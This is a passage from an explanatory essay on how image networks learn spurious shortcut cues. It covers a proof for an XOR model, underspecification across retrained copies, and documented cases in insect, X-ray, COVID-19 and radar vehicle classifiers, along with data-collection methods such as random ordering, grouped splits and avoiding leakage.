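Explanations like this are hard to prove for real networks, whose layers affect one another during training. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives a proof for a network with two layers. Each example is a long list of 1s and −1s. The label is 1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same. Neither number helps predict the label without the other, so the network has to learn the combination. The third number is a spurious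 cue that equals the label in most examples, and the rest are noise.

When the cue and the label disagree in very few training examples, the network gets almost all examples right where they agree and almost all wrong where they disagree. This happens even though the same amount of training would be enough to learn the intended rule if the cue weren't there.

The proof shows how the network comes to rely on the cue instead of the intended rule. At first, the parts of the weights that respond to the cue and those that respond to the intended combination both grow at a steady percentage rate. But training strengthens the response to the cue much more at the start, because the network can use the cue directly. The cue soon determines nearly every answer. Most examples then have small errors and produce only small corrections, so the response to the intended combination almost stops growing.

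The exceptions matter more as training continues. Suppose that 99 of every 100 examples agree with the cue, and that the network gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on each of them. Each has an error of 0.01, and together these errors add up to 0.99. The one exception also has an error of 0.99, because the network gives its right answer a probability of only 0.01. The exception now reduces the weight on the cue by as much as the other 99 examples increase it, so the weight stops growing.

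*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes that a model can still learn the intended rule. Once relying on the cue can no longer improve its results on the ordinary examples, the exceptions have more influence on training, and in capable models this can be enough to overcome the tendency to rely on the cue. LaBonte and Muthukumar saw something similar in simulations with a larger share of exceptions. Several units in the network learned the intended rule after about 500 steps, while others continued to rely on the cue.

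They also give a formula for how long the intended rule takes to catch up in a simplified, one-unit version. If the intended rule starts with a weight of 0.01, cutting the exceptions from 10% of the data to 1% makes it take four to five times as long. A builder who stops training when the test score looks good could therefore stop too early. But the formula leaves out most of what happens in a full network, and the proof covers only one artificial task with a vanishing share of exceptions. The proof shows that ordinary training can suppress a rule the network is able to learn, but not how often this happens with photographs.

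### What counts as simple

Geirhos and colleagues compare networks' tendency to learn easy rules to the way speakers shorten "airplane" to "plane". They add that what is easy depends on the speaker, and that for a network it depends on the design, the training data, the measure of error and the procedure that adjusts the weights. For standard image networks, texture is easy to learn. If someone fills the outline of a cat with elephant-skin texture, such a network classifies the image as an elephant, though most people would see a cat.

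Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues pass on a colleague's story about rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint on its walls. The rats had seemed to be using slight differences in colour, although rats have poor colour vision. The experimenters had assumed that the walls differed only in colour, probably because that was the only difference they could notice themselves.

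Researchers disagree about where the networks' preference for simple solutions comes from. Many attribute it to the training procedure, which moves towards simple solutions first. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes work that attributes it to the form of the network, since even untrained networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions. Both explanations could be true. If the form of the network contributes, changing the training procedure alone may not remove the preference.

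According to *Navigating Shortcuts*, networks sometimes learn a spurious cue that is no easier than the intended rule, so simplicity isn't the whole explanation. They are also likely to prefer a less noisy cue. If half the tanks are so well hidden that they barely show in the photographs, while the sky is always visible, the sky is the better guide within that collection.

### When more data helps

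A common reply is that a bigger collection will contain enough exceptions to rule out the shortcut. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain when this should work. They treat learning as a way to write down all the labels as briefly as possible. A learner has to pay once to describe its rule, then pay a little for each example that the rule doesn't predict well. Apart from a part that is the same for every rule, the total cost is

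cost = length of the rule + number of examples × extra cost per example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe plus 0.5 bits per photograph, while the intended rule takes 1,100 bits plus only 0.1 bits per photograph. With 1,000 photographs, the shortcut needs 600 bits in total and the intended rule needs 1,200, so the shortcut has the lower total. The totals are equal at 2,500 photographs, and beyond that the intended rule needs fewer bits.

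But there may be a third rule, which identifies every place in the collection from small details in the background and uses stored information about each one. Suppose this rule takes 11,100 bits to describe and needs no extra bits per photograph. The intended rule then needs the fewest bits in total only between 2,500 and 100,000 photographs. Beyond that, the third rule needs the fewest, and more photographs from the same places increase its advantage.

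Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to classify handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. They coloured the digits so that the colour partly predicted the answer. In some experiments they also added small patterns at the edge of the picture, which predicted the answer very well but took a lot of data to learn. They trained networks on datasets of different sizes, and the sizes at which the networks switched from one kind of feature to another closely matched the predictions, with a correlation of 0.976.

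The match is impressive, but the experimental setup made it easier to achieve. The researchers estimated the length of each rule from how quickly a network learned it, so a "simple" rule is partly just one that networks learn quickly. They also knew all the features in advance, which nobody does with real photographs.

The theory also implies that adding more photographs of the same kind doesn't help if the cue is perfect. When every tank is under cloud, the weather rule incurs no extra penalty on any photograph, however many are added.

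A network can also learn a cue that is rare in its training data. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) took training sets of at least 50,000 pictures and added a fixed pattern, such as a small patch or random noise across the whole picture, to a few pictures from one class. They then added the same pattern to test pictures and counted how often this raised the network's probability for that class by more than a tenth. With the strongest noise pattern, altering one to three training pictures was enough for a clear effect.

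The networks' accuracy on ordinary test pictures hardly changed. They had learned to recognise both the objects and the pattern, which makes them rather like Goodman's gemologist with "grue" in her notebook. Their answers look normal until the pattern appears, so even a large test set can't expose the difference if it doesn't include the pattern.

### Equal scores, different rules

If the data don't determine which rule a network learns, the rule may depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers used at the start of training. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many systems that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

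They introduce the idea with an epidemic. In a standard model, the number of infected people at first grows at the rate

β − 1/D

where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days for which a person stays infectious. Suppose the early cases grow at a rate of 0.2 per day. This fits β = 0.3 with D = 10, and it fits β = 0.7 with D = 2 just as well. But in the first case about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 5%. No amount of care in fitting the early cases would tell a forecaster which peak to expect.

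For a full-scale test, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on ImageNet, changing only the random numbers between copies. They also finished training 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection, on ImageNet. They tested every copy on ordinary pictures, pictures with artificial damage, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

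| Test | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet pictures | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Coarse pixels | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies had nearly identical scores on ordinary pictures. On coarsely pixelated pictures, the ResNet-50 copies' scores differed about twenty times as much, and their ordinary scores did not reliably predict which copies would do best. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for about 51% of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with about 25% of ordinary pictures of the same kinds of object.

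However, most of the damage was common to all the copies. Every ResNet-50 lost more than half its accuracy on coarsely pixelated images, and choosing the best of the 50 copies would have recovered only a few points. So although chance affects how a network fails, a network can also fail badly for reasons that have little to do with chance.

The same thing happened in systems closer to real use. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies varied more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test, and a difference this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.007). The evidence from ten copies of a network for skin conditions was weaker. Accuracy varied between copies for some skin types, but the variation looked like more than chance for only one of them.

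The researchers also trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge how similar two sentences are. The copies did about equally well on the main test, with correlations to human ratings between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then checked whether each copy rated a sentence about a doctor, for example, as closer to one about a man than to one about a woman. Across professions, the correlation between this tendency and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 in some copies to 0.7 in others. A company that trained only one copy couldn't tell from the main test how closely the copy followed these gender patterns.

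Training several copies of a model and comparing them on new kinds of data can show that the rule they learn depends on chance. D'Amour and colleagues describe their method as conservative, because small random changes explore only some of the rules that would fit. If tanks always appear with clouds in the training photographs and training strongly favours the weather, fifty copies of the tank network might all learn to detect the weather instead of tanks. Comparing them might then not reveal the error, because they could agree on every new photograph.

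## Documented cases of models relying on the wrong cue

Thomas Dietterich said his insect project had repeated the mistake in the tank story, and he explained how. The project covered 54 kinds of insects, kept in vials of alcohol in boxes sorted by kind. The students he hired to photograph them finished one box before starting the next. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and looked different from one day to the next, so the bubbles in the photographs differed by kind of insect.

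Dietterich's insect classifier did surprisingly well, but a *saliency map*, which marks the parts of a photograph that most influence the output, showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. His account, quoted in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, gives no accuracy figures, so it's unclear how badly the classifier would have done without those bubbles. But he was describing his own project, which makes this much better evidence than any version of the tank story.

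A similar failure occurred in a public contest to classify photographs of fish. Gidi Shperber wrote in 2017 that a standard image network solved the problem almost immediately, then failed on the contest's validation photographs. The kind of fish could be predicted from the boat where the photograph was taken. The validation photographs exposed the fault before anybody relied on the network.

### Ink and rulers

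In 2019, Winkler and colleagues tested how doctors' ink marks affect Moleanalyzer-Pro, a commercial program for detecting skin cancer. They compared photographs of the same spots with and without ink, and found that the ink made the program more likely to classify a spot as malignant. Another team found that a ruler in the picture had the same effect on their network, because dermatologists tend to measure only the spots that worry them.

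Branwen, who describes both cases, doubts that they are faults. Ordinary medical photographs also contain ink, and he sees no reason to remove it if it makes the program more accurate and doctors keep marking spots the same way. He would want a trial in several hospitals that follows every patient until the diagnosis is certain.

Comparing a program's scores for photographs of skin with and without ink shows that its output depends on something other than the skin, though it doesn't show any loss of accuracy. This dependence matters for how a doctor should use the program. Suppose a doctor is slightly worried about a spot, marks it, and then gets a high score from the program. She may treat the score as a second opinion, although it partly reflects her own decision to mark the spot. The program could mislead her in this way even if it were very accurate across all patients.

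### Chest X-rays from three hospital systems

The loss of accuracy is easier to measure when the same kind of image is available from several places. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley et al., 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of X-rays labeled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

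They measured performance by AUC, short for "area under the curve". The AUC is the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect network gets 1.

A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from those two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. When the researchers set it to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, as a screening program might, it gave false alarms on 29% of the X-rays without pneumonia from the first two places and on 77% of those from Indiana.

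Most of the 0.931 can be explained without any medicine. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. If a is the share of pneumonia X-rays that come from Mount Sinai, and b is the share of all other X-rays that do, then

AUC = ½ + (a − b)/2

In the whole collection, a is about 91% and b is about 20%, so this program would have an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried the same thing on the held-out X-rays and got 0.861.

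The results within each hospital system support this explanation. The network trained on both systems had an AUC of 0.805 on Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH X-rays alone. Networks trained on a single system scored 0.802 (Mount Sinai) and 0.750 (NIH) on their own X-rays. The combined network was therefore hardly better at finding pneumonia within either system. It scored much higher on the mixture because it could use the difference between the two systems.

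To check that a network can recognise where an X-ray comes from, the researchers trained one to do only that. It was right for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One obvious cue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to show left and right, but covering it wouldn't have solved the problem. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% confidence.

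X-rays from a single hospital also contain such cues. Within Mount Sinai, another network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error in 6,254 pictures. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored the emergency pictures with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they checked the pictures by hand.

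They then tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause. They built five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varied only how the cases were divided between the two sites.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on held-out X-rays from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
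| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the held-out score predicted the score in Indiana well. As the rates moved apart, the held-out score rose while the score in Indiana fell. A hospital choosing among these five networks by held-out score would have picked the one that did worst in Indiana.

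The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia. The gap between the two scores is clear in each of the four unequal collections, but the networks' ranking in Indiana could be partly due to chance.

The original comparison is also less damning than it first looks. The combined network scored 0.815 in Indiana, against 0.725 and 0.756 for the networks trained on NIH or Mount Sinai alone, so combining the data may well have produced a better network, though the difference could also be luck. It would have been a mistake to expect its 0.931 to hold elsewhere. Accuracy was clearly lower at outside hospitals in only three of the five comparisons, and neither single-source network did clearly worse in Indiana than on data from its own source. Mount Sinai also had sicker patients and a looser standard for labelling an X-ray as pneumonia, which could account for some of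 the differences.

### COVID-19 from pictures in journals

Mount Sinai had many patients without pneumonia, so the source of an image was an imperfect cue for the disease. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers built detectors from collections in which all the images of patients with COVID-19 came from one source and all the images of patients without it came from another. A detector could therefore use any consistent difference between the sources to separate the two groups perfectly.

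According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, most published papers on detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays took their images without the disease from a collection from children aged one to five in Guangzhou. If the COVID-19 patients were adults, a network could score very well just by telling adults from small children.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a detector of COVID-19 in X-rays to see what such a detector learns. They trained it on 408 positive X-rays from a public collection assembled from journal articles and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. They then tested it on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

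DeGrave and colleagues report that their network's AUC fell from 0.992 on held-out X-rays from the first collection to 0.76 on the Spanish X-rays, a loss of about half its advantage over guessing. They also trained a network on the Spanish X-rays, expecting fewer spurious cues because the images all came from one region. Its AUC fell from 0.995 on held-out Spanish X-rays to 0.70 on the first collection. Even in Spain, the negative X-rays came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, at different times.

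Saliency maps often highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the picture and the letters that mark left and right. The letters had a different style in each source. To test their importance, the researchers swapped the letters between a positive and a negative picture. The negative picture's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to almost 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

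The positive picture still had a predicted probability of about 99% after receiving the other letter, so letters weren't the network's only cue. It also used the position of the shoulders. When the researchers moved the shoulders in a negative picture up to the top corners, where they usually appeared in the positive ones, the predicted probability rose again.

DeGrave and colleagues tested whether the results in Spain were poor because the disease may have been harder to see in those X-rays. Patients in journal articles often have obvious signs of disease in their lungs, while many of the Spanish patients had only a positive laboratory test. The gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. It also remained when they used simpler models.

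The researchers concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease. This is plausible, although they could not measure the share exactly. They also trained a separate kind of network to make negative pictures look positive, and it changed the lungs in a medically sensible way as well as altering the letters. The data therefore contained real signs that networks could learn.

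Even the 0.76 may be too high. The difference in shoulder position also appeared in the Spanish collection, so a network that used it could gain some accuracy there without using any information from the lungs. An external test doesn't reveal reliance on a cue that also works in the external data.

Later work suggests that the quality of these collections varied a lot. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that detect particular cues in a collection. Tests with these networks showed that sharpness and contrast could reveal the answer in COVIDx, an early public collection by computer scientists, but not in three collections that medical professionals had compiled. Those three may still contain other cues.

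The harm to patients was probably small. Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI Models Rely on Shortcuts* mentions evidence that several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, one of the faulty models, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent, mainly because doctors had laboratory tests, though he said complete information about where hospitals had installed such models wasn't available.

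### Radar images of military vehicles

The closest real counterpart to the tank story is a set of radar images called MSTAR, which two US military research agencies released in the late 1990s. The images show ten types of vehicle, including the T-62 and T-72 tanks. A network can still rely on the ground in the images instead of the vehicles, though not on whether the day was sunny, because this kind of radar works at night and in any weather.

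In the standard test for recognizing vehicles in radar images, a network learns from images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and has to identify the same vehicles at 15 degrees. Recent networks get about 99% right. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle*, Shaya (2026) tested how much of this accuracy depends on the vehicles by erasing them. Each image was 128 by 128 pixels, with the vehicle in the middle. He set the central 96 by 96 pixels to zero, leaving only a narrow frame of ground, and trained and tested a network on what remained. The network still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

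Networks can rely on the ground because it looks much the same in the training and test images of a given vehicle. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) attributes part of the problem to the ratio between the vehicle's and the ground's radar reflections, which was also similar in the training and test images. When the researchers varied this ratio at random, networks relied less on the ground, but large networks still picked up its texture.

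Shaya's test shows that the ground is enough to identify most of the vehicles. This doesn't prove that a network shown the whole image uses the ground, because the vehicle is enough too. Accuracy was 98.5% when he instead erased everything outside a central square of 64 by 64 pixels.

Shaya reviews some older experiments that come closer to answering this. Belloni and colleagues tested a network that had learned from whole images and was right 98% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 33% when they erased the ground from the test images and to 27% when they erased the vehicles, so it seems to have needed both. However, an image with a large blank area looks unlike anything in training, and that alone could confuse a network. Geng and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the ground with other ground, and accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%. This is better evidence that networks trained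 in the usual way rely heavily on the background.

Researchers have known about the problem since at least 2004, when Schumacher and colleagues warned that high scores on MSTAR might not carry over to real conditions. MSTAR was still the main test in its field after that, and researchers kept reporting scores that partly depended on this known cue.

A newer collection, ATRNet-STAR, has images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of surroundings. Shaya trained networks on images from the two simplest surroundings, sandstone and bare soil, then tested them on images of vehicles among factories, city streets and trees. Random guessing would identify the vehicle type correctly 2.5% of the time.

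| What the network saw | New images from the training surroundings | Images from new surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Only the background | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Only a square around the vehicle | 94.7% | 30.8% |

Removing most of the background improved the network's accuracy in new surroundings by eight points, so the background had been causing errors there.

But the background outside the square explains only a small part of the failure. Accuracy fell by 74 points with the whole image, and still fell by 64 when the network saw only the square. The background inside the square may explain some of the remaining loss. The square was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle fits in a box of 45 by 45, so about two thirds of the square was still ground. The rest of the loss could be due to other changes between the surroundings, or to the small number of training images.

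### How common and how serious

These cases don't show how often models rely on the wrong cue, because researchers are more likely to publish when they find a spurious cue, and nobody can count the cues that everyone missed. But the fault occurs in very different kinds of work. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* mentions a model for sheet metal manufacturing that was supposed to predict quality from the forces on the metal but relied on production speed. It also mentions programs that judged whether a text was positive or negative partly by how often it used common function words.

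When the two classes in a dataset come from very different sources, a misleading cue is likely even if nobody has identified it. In 2016, Wu and Zhang claimed that a network could tell criminals from other people by their faces. Their photographs of criminals were government ID photos, while most of the others came from the websites of organisations such as law firms and estate agents. Branwen is highly skeptical of the result for this reason, though he knows of no direct attempt to repeat it.

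In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros measured the problem across several well-known collections of ordinary photographs. They trained a program to guess which collection a picture came from, and it did better than chance, which shouldn't be possible if each collection is a fair sample of the visual world. They also trained classifiers on one collection and tested them on another. A car classifier trained on ImageNet scored 57% on ImageNet but 36% on a collection called PASCAL.

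The classifier lost more than a third of its score, although the task had the same name in both collections. Branwen views this result optimistically, because no classifier's score fell to nearly zero and all of them had learned something useful about the objects. The classifiers also used an older method rather than neural networks. In a later comparison on PASCAL, a classifier of the older type recognised horses by a copyright mark on the photographs, while a neural network relied on the horses themselves. However, the network may have recognised aeroplanes partly by the sky behind them.

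Better networks can be better at detecting small traces of a picture's origin. Zech's network could tell nearly perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. Carter, Jain and colleagues, in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found that networks could score well on popular tests even when the pictures no longer contained anything a person would consider meaningful. A network that can use such faint traces will score better if they correlate with the correct answer, and its builders will have more trouble spotting them.

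Branwen argues that if this problem were serious and common, people could list many systems that became entirely useless after deployment, instead of repeating an old legend. This is a fair point about the most extreme failures. The insect classifier, the fish classifier and the COVID-19 detectors all look like research or contest projects, and no one is known to have been harmed before their faults were found. None of the networks with measured results fell to chance accuracy in new places.

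A model can be too inaccurate to rely on without being entirely useless. A COVID-19 detector with an AUC of 0.70 does better than guessing, but it ranks a healthy person above a sick one 30% of the time, which would make it a poor basis for treating patients. People can also list only the failures they know about, and they may never notice a system that loses only some of its accuracy.

Branwen also thinks that the fault tends to limit itself, because a system's mistakes in use will provide new examples to correct it. This works if somebody finds out the right answer. A fisherman can see that the program has named the wrong fish. But if a program misses a tumour, the hospital may not learn of the mistake for months, and may never add the picture to the training data.

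Correct answers from people could teach a program the wrong rule, even when many people check one another's answers. On iNaturalist, users upload photographs of wildlife, a program suggests names, and other users confirm or correct them. A participant in the forum discussion *Insect plant associations undermining computer vision recommendations* complained that users can recognise some striking insects on milkweed even in a bad photograph, and that when they confirm the name, the program learns that a tiny orange blur on a plant may well be one of these insects. This is one user's explanation, not a study.

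### Whether more and better data removes the problem

Branwen makes a stronger case against the exact failure in the tank story. Developers usually adjust the brightness of all their pictures to a common scale, which largely removes overall differences in brightness. They also train on copies of each picture that have been shifted, flipped, lightened or darkened, which teaches the network to ignore such changes. Image networks respond more readily to edges and shapes than to average brightness. Most developers also start with a network that has already learned to sort a million varied photographs into a thousand classes, then train it a little further on their own pictures.

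This *pretraining* is probably his most important reason. A trick such as "dark means tank" can't separate a thousand kinds of object in pictures from many photographers, so the network has to learn more useful features first. In one demonstration from 2017, covering the sky in a picture of a tank made little difference to a network trained on such photographs, but covering the tank's treads made a bigger difference.

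This is convincing for overall brightness but much less so for spurious cues in general, because several of these precautions were already in place in the cases above. Zech, DeGrave and Shaya all used networks pretrained on ImageNet, of a type that responds to edges and shapes. Shaya also adjusted the contrast of every image and trained on flipped and shifted copies. These steps don't remove a metal letter or the texture of a field. The letter also has sharp edges, which pretraining on photographs teaches a network to detect.

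Shaya tested SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images by filling in missing parts of them. It did about as well as the network pretrained on photographs when given whole images from the standard tests, and better than that network when the vehicles were erased.

| Pretraining | MSTAR, whole image | MSTAR, vehicle erased | ATRNet-STAR, whole image | ATRNet-STAR, vehicle erased |
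|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 99.1% | 73.3% | 90.8% | 63.3% |
| Radar images | 99.1% | 79.2% | 91.3% | 67.5% |

Shaya suggests, but did not test, that a network learns a lot about ground texture when it practises filling in radar images, because ground takes up so much of each picture. The difference appeared every time he repeated the training, but he compared only two networks, each trained in only one way, and he didn't run this test on models that learn from pictures and text together. The result counts against the hope that pretraining on the right kind of picture will solve the problem, but it doesn't show that pretraining usually makes things worse.

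A larger collection with more varied surroundings can have the same fault. ATRNet-STAR has almost 100,000 images, yet the background alone was enough to identify 63.3% of the vehicles in the standard test. The organisers of that test split the images at random between training and testing. Images of one vehicle from slightly different directions are almost identical, so many test images probably had a near copy among the training images, showing the same patch of ground.

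Scale seems to reduce, but not eliminate, the errors that image classifiers make when objects appear in unusual settings. In experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, a network with much more pretraining was right about twice as often as the standard one on photographs of such objects. Its larger design may explain some of the improvement, and it was still far less accurate on these photographs than on ordinary ones.

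Making training data more varied may help little if the amount of data stays the same. Shaya trained networks on ATRNet-STAR images taken from one, two or three different angles, always with 230 images per vehicle, and tested them at an angle 15 degrees away from the nearest training angle. Average accuracy was 57.9% with one training angle, 57.5% with two and 56.3% with three. The distance to the nearest training angle mattered much more, and at 45 degrees away, accuracy was only 26%. A builder limited to a fixed number of pictures might do better to take them under conditions close to those of use than to vary the conditions widely.

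Varied training images can even reduce accuracy if the variety is uneven. In another experiment, most of the vehicles had training images from the test angle and a few did not. The network recognized those few less accurately than when no vehicle had such images (9.0% instead of 22.4% at a gap of 45 degrees), and it mostly mistook them for vehicles it had seen from that angle. The angle had probably become a cue, since every training image from that angle showed one of the other vehicles. Similarly, adding images from a second hospital gave the X-ray network more variety but also let it use the hospital to predict pneumonia.

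## Collecting and testing data so that the wrong cue fails

Knowing which hospital an X-ray came from no longer helped predict pneumonia once the disease was equally common in the X-rays from both sites. Developers can aim for such balance when they collect examples, test for problems afterwards, or try to correct an imbalance during training.

### Taking the photographs in random order

Suppose a team needs 200 photographs of a wood, about half of them with a tank. The easiest plan is to take all the tank pictures first, remove the tank, and then photograph the empty wood. Anything else that changes between the two sessions becomes a possible cue.

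The team could instead toss a coin before each photograph to decide whether to include the tank. The toss doesn't depend on the clouds or the time of day, so the tank will appear about equally often in cloud and sunshine, and in the morning and afternoon.

Randomizing the order of the pictures also works for cues nobody has thought of. In Minsky's version of the tank story, the two rolls of film were developed differently. If the photographer flips a coin to decide the order, each roll contains pictures with and without tanks, and a roll that comes out dark darkens both kinds. This works even if the photographer knows nothing about developing film. Random order would also have dealt with the bubbles in Dietterich's insect photographs.

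Moving a tank in and out of a wood a hundred times is slow, so a team might prefer to toss the coin once a day. The number of days then becomes important. If half of all days are cloudy, the chance that the weather and the tanks match perfectly over n days, or are perfectly reversed, is

2 × (½)ⁿ

Over ten days, the chance that any one randomly varying cue will match the tanks perfectly is 1 in 512. If 1,000 such cues vary from day to day, such as the wind or a smudge on the lens, about two of them will match by chance on average. Over twenty days, the expected number falls to 0.002. Taking more photographs on each of the ten days wouldn't help, because protection against unknown cues depends on the number of coin tosses.

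Random order can't separate the tank from its effects. A tank raises dust, for example, and a network that learned to detect dust would miss a tank that hadn't moved for a week. Random order also wasn't possible in Harrowell's version, where the Red Army usually trained in good weather and the photographers couldn't choose when the tanks came out.

### Both classes under every condition

A coin toss balances conditions only approximately. For conditions it can name, the team can do better by taking equal numbers of pictures with and without tanks in each combination of sun or cloud and morning or afternoon. Counting tank or no tank, that makes eight combinations. Each further two-way condition doubles the number, so ten conditions would need 2,048. A sensible team would balance the few conditions it is most worried about and rely on the coin toss for the rest.

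The same idea works as a test. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes a version by N. Katherine Hayles in which a network learns to tell real tanks from plywood ones. The network fails when someone tests it on both kinds in the same landscape, because it had relied on the clouds, which no longer differ between the two.

### Splitting by day, place or camera

Builders usually choose the held-out photographs at random, which can put one picture in the training set and another taken seconds later in the held-out set. A *grouped split* avoids this by keeping everything from one day, place, camera or patient in the same set.

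If every picture of a tank came from one cloudy day and every picture of empty woods came from one sunny day, splitting the pictures into training and test sets by day would leave only one class to train on. The builders would discover the problem before training.

The model in Whitby's version would still pass a test on a grouped split, though. If the army uses the range every morning and the photographer returns every afternoon, the held-out days have the same shadows as the training days. A grouped split reveals a cue found in only one group, such as a particular patch of ground, but misses one that all the groups share.

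### Tests on other people's photographs, and on edited ones

An external test uses photographs that other people took elsewhere, as the Pentagon's test did in the best-known version of the tank story. Such a test can reveal cues that nobody suspected, but a model that relied on good weather would pass again on new pictures of Soviet tanks on exercise.

A low external score doesn't show which cue the network used, and the new pictures may just be harder. Changing one thing at a time is more informative. The team can erase the tank from a picture, or put it against a different background, and see whether the network still outputs "tank". Neither test requires the team to guess in advance which part of the background matters.

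As with the radar images, a blank area left by editing can itself change a network's output, so the team should also erase a patch of trees of the same size and compare the results. Changing the background won't reveal a cue on the tank itself. If every picture shows the same tank, the network may have learned the number on its turret.

A Reddit user's version from 2015, which Branwen also collected, combines both kinds of test. In it, the US Army was testing image recognition for missiles in northern Germany. The system worked very well there but badly in other surroundings. It scored other vehicles in the same forests about as high as tanks, but failed to detect tanks on desert ranges. The poor results elsewhere showed that something was wrong, and the high scores for other vehicles suggested that the system was responding to the trees. There is no more evidence for this story than for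 the others, but the method is sound.

| Method | Tanks on a cloudy day, empty wood on a sunny one | Tanks in the morning, none after lunch | A separate roll of film for each class | Soviet tanks out only in good weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | Prevents the fault | Prevents it | Prevents it | Can't be done |
| Both classes under each condition | Prevents it if the team thinks of weather | Prevents it if the team thinks of time | Prevents it if the team thinks of film | Needs tanks in bad weather |
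| Split by day or roll | Reveals it | Misses it | Reveals it | Misses it |
| External test | Reveals it if the weather varies | Reveals it if the timetable differs | Reveals it if the film is treated alike | Misses it if the army's habits are the same |
| Tank erased or background exchanged | Reveals it | Reveals it | Reveals it | Reveals it |

### Leakage

A held-out test is also worthless if information from the test examples has reached the training process. This can happen before anyone trains a network. Suppose a team has ten photographs and 1,000 random yes-or-no measurements of each. By chance, about one of the measurements will match the labels of all ten photographs. If the team first picks that measurement and then sets aside five of the photographs as a test, the measurement will score 100% on it.

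If the team had looked only at the five training photographs, about 31 measurements would have matched the labels on all five. Whichever measurement the team picked would probably have been right on only about half of the test photographs.

Lones advises researchers to set the test data aside at the start and use it once, at the end. He also warns against making altered copies of the examples before splitting the data, since a brightened copy of a training photograph may then end up in the test set.

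So far, leakage has meant that the input carries a trace of the answer. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, use the word more broadly to include any failure to keep the training and test data apart, any use of information the model shouldn't have, and any test set that doesn't represent the cases a scientific claim is about. The last of these covers the usual tank story.

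Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 survey, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. The running list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, last updated in May 2024, covers 648 affected papers in 30 fields. The list draws on 41 papers that report such errors.

Some of the errors are elementary. Fourteen of the 41 entries include studies with no separate test set. Eleven involve test examples that weren't independent of the training examples, a problem that grouped splits address. One of these eleven entries covers satellite imaging, where all 17 papers reviewed had this problem.

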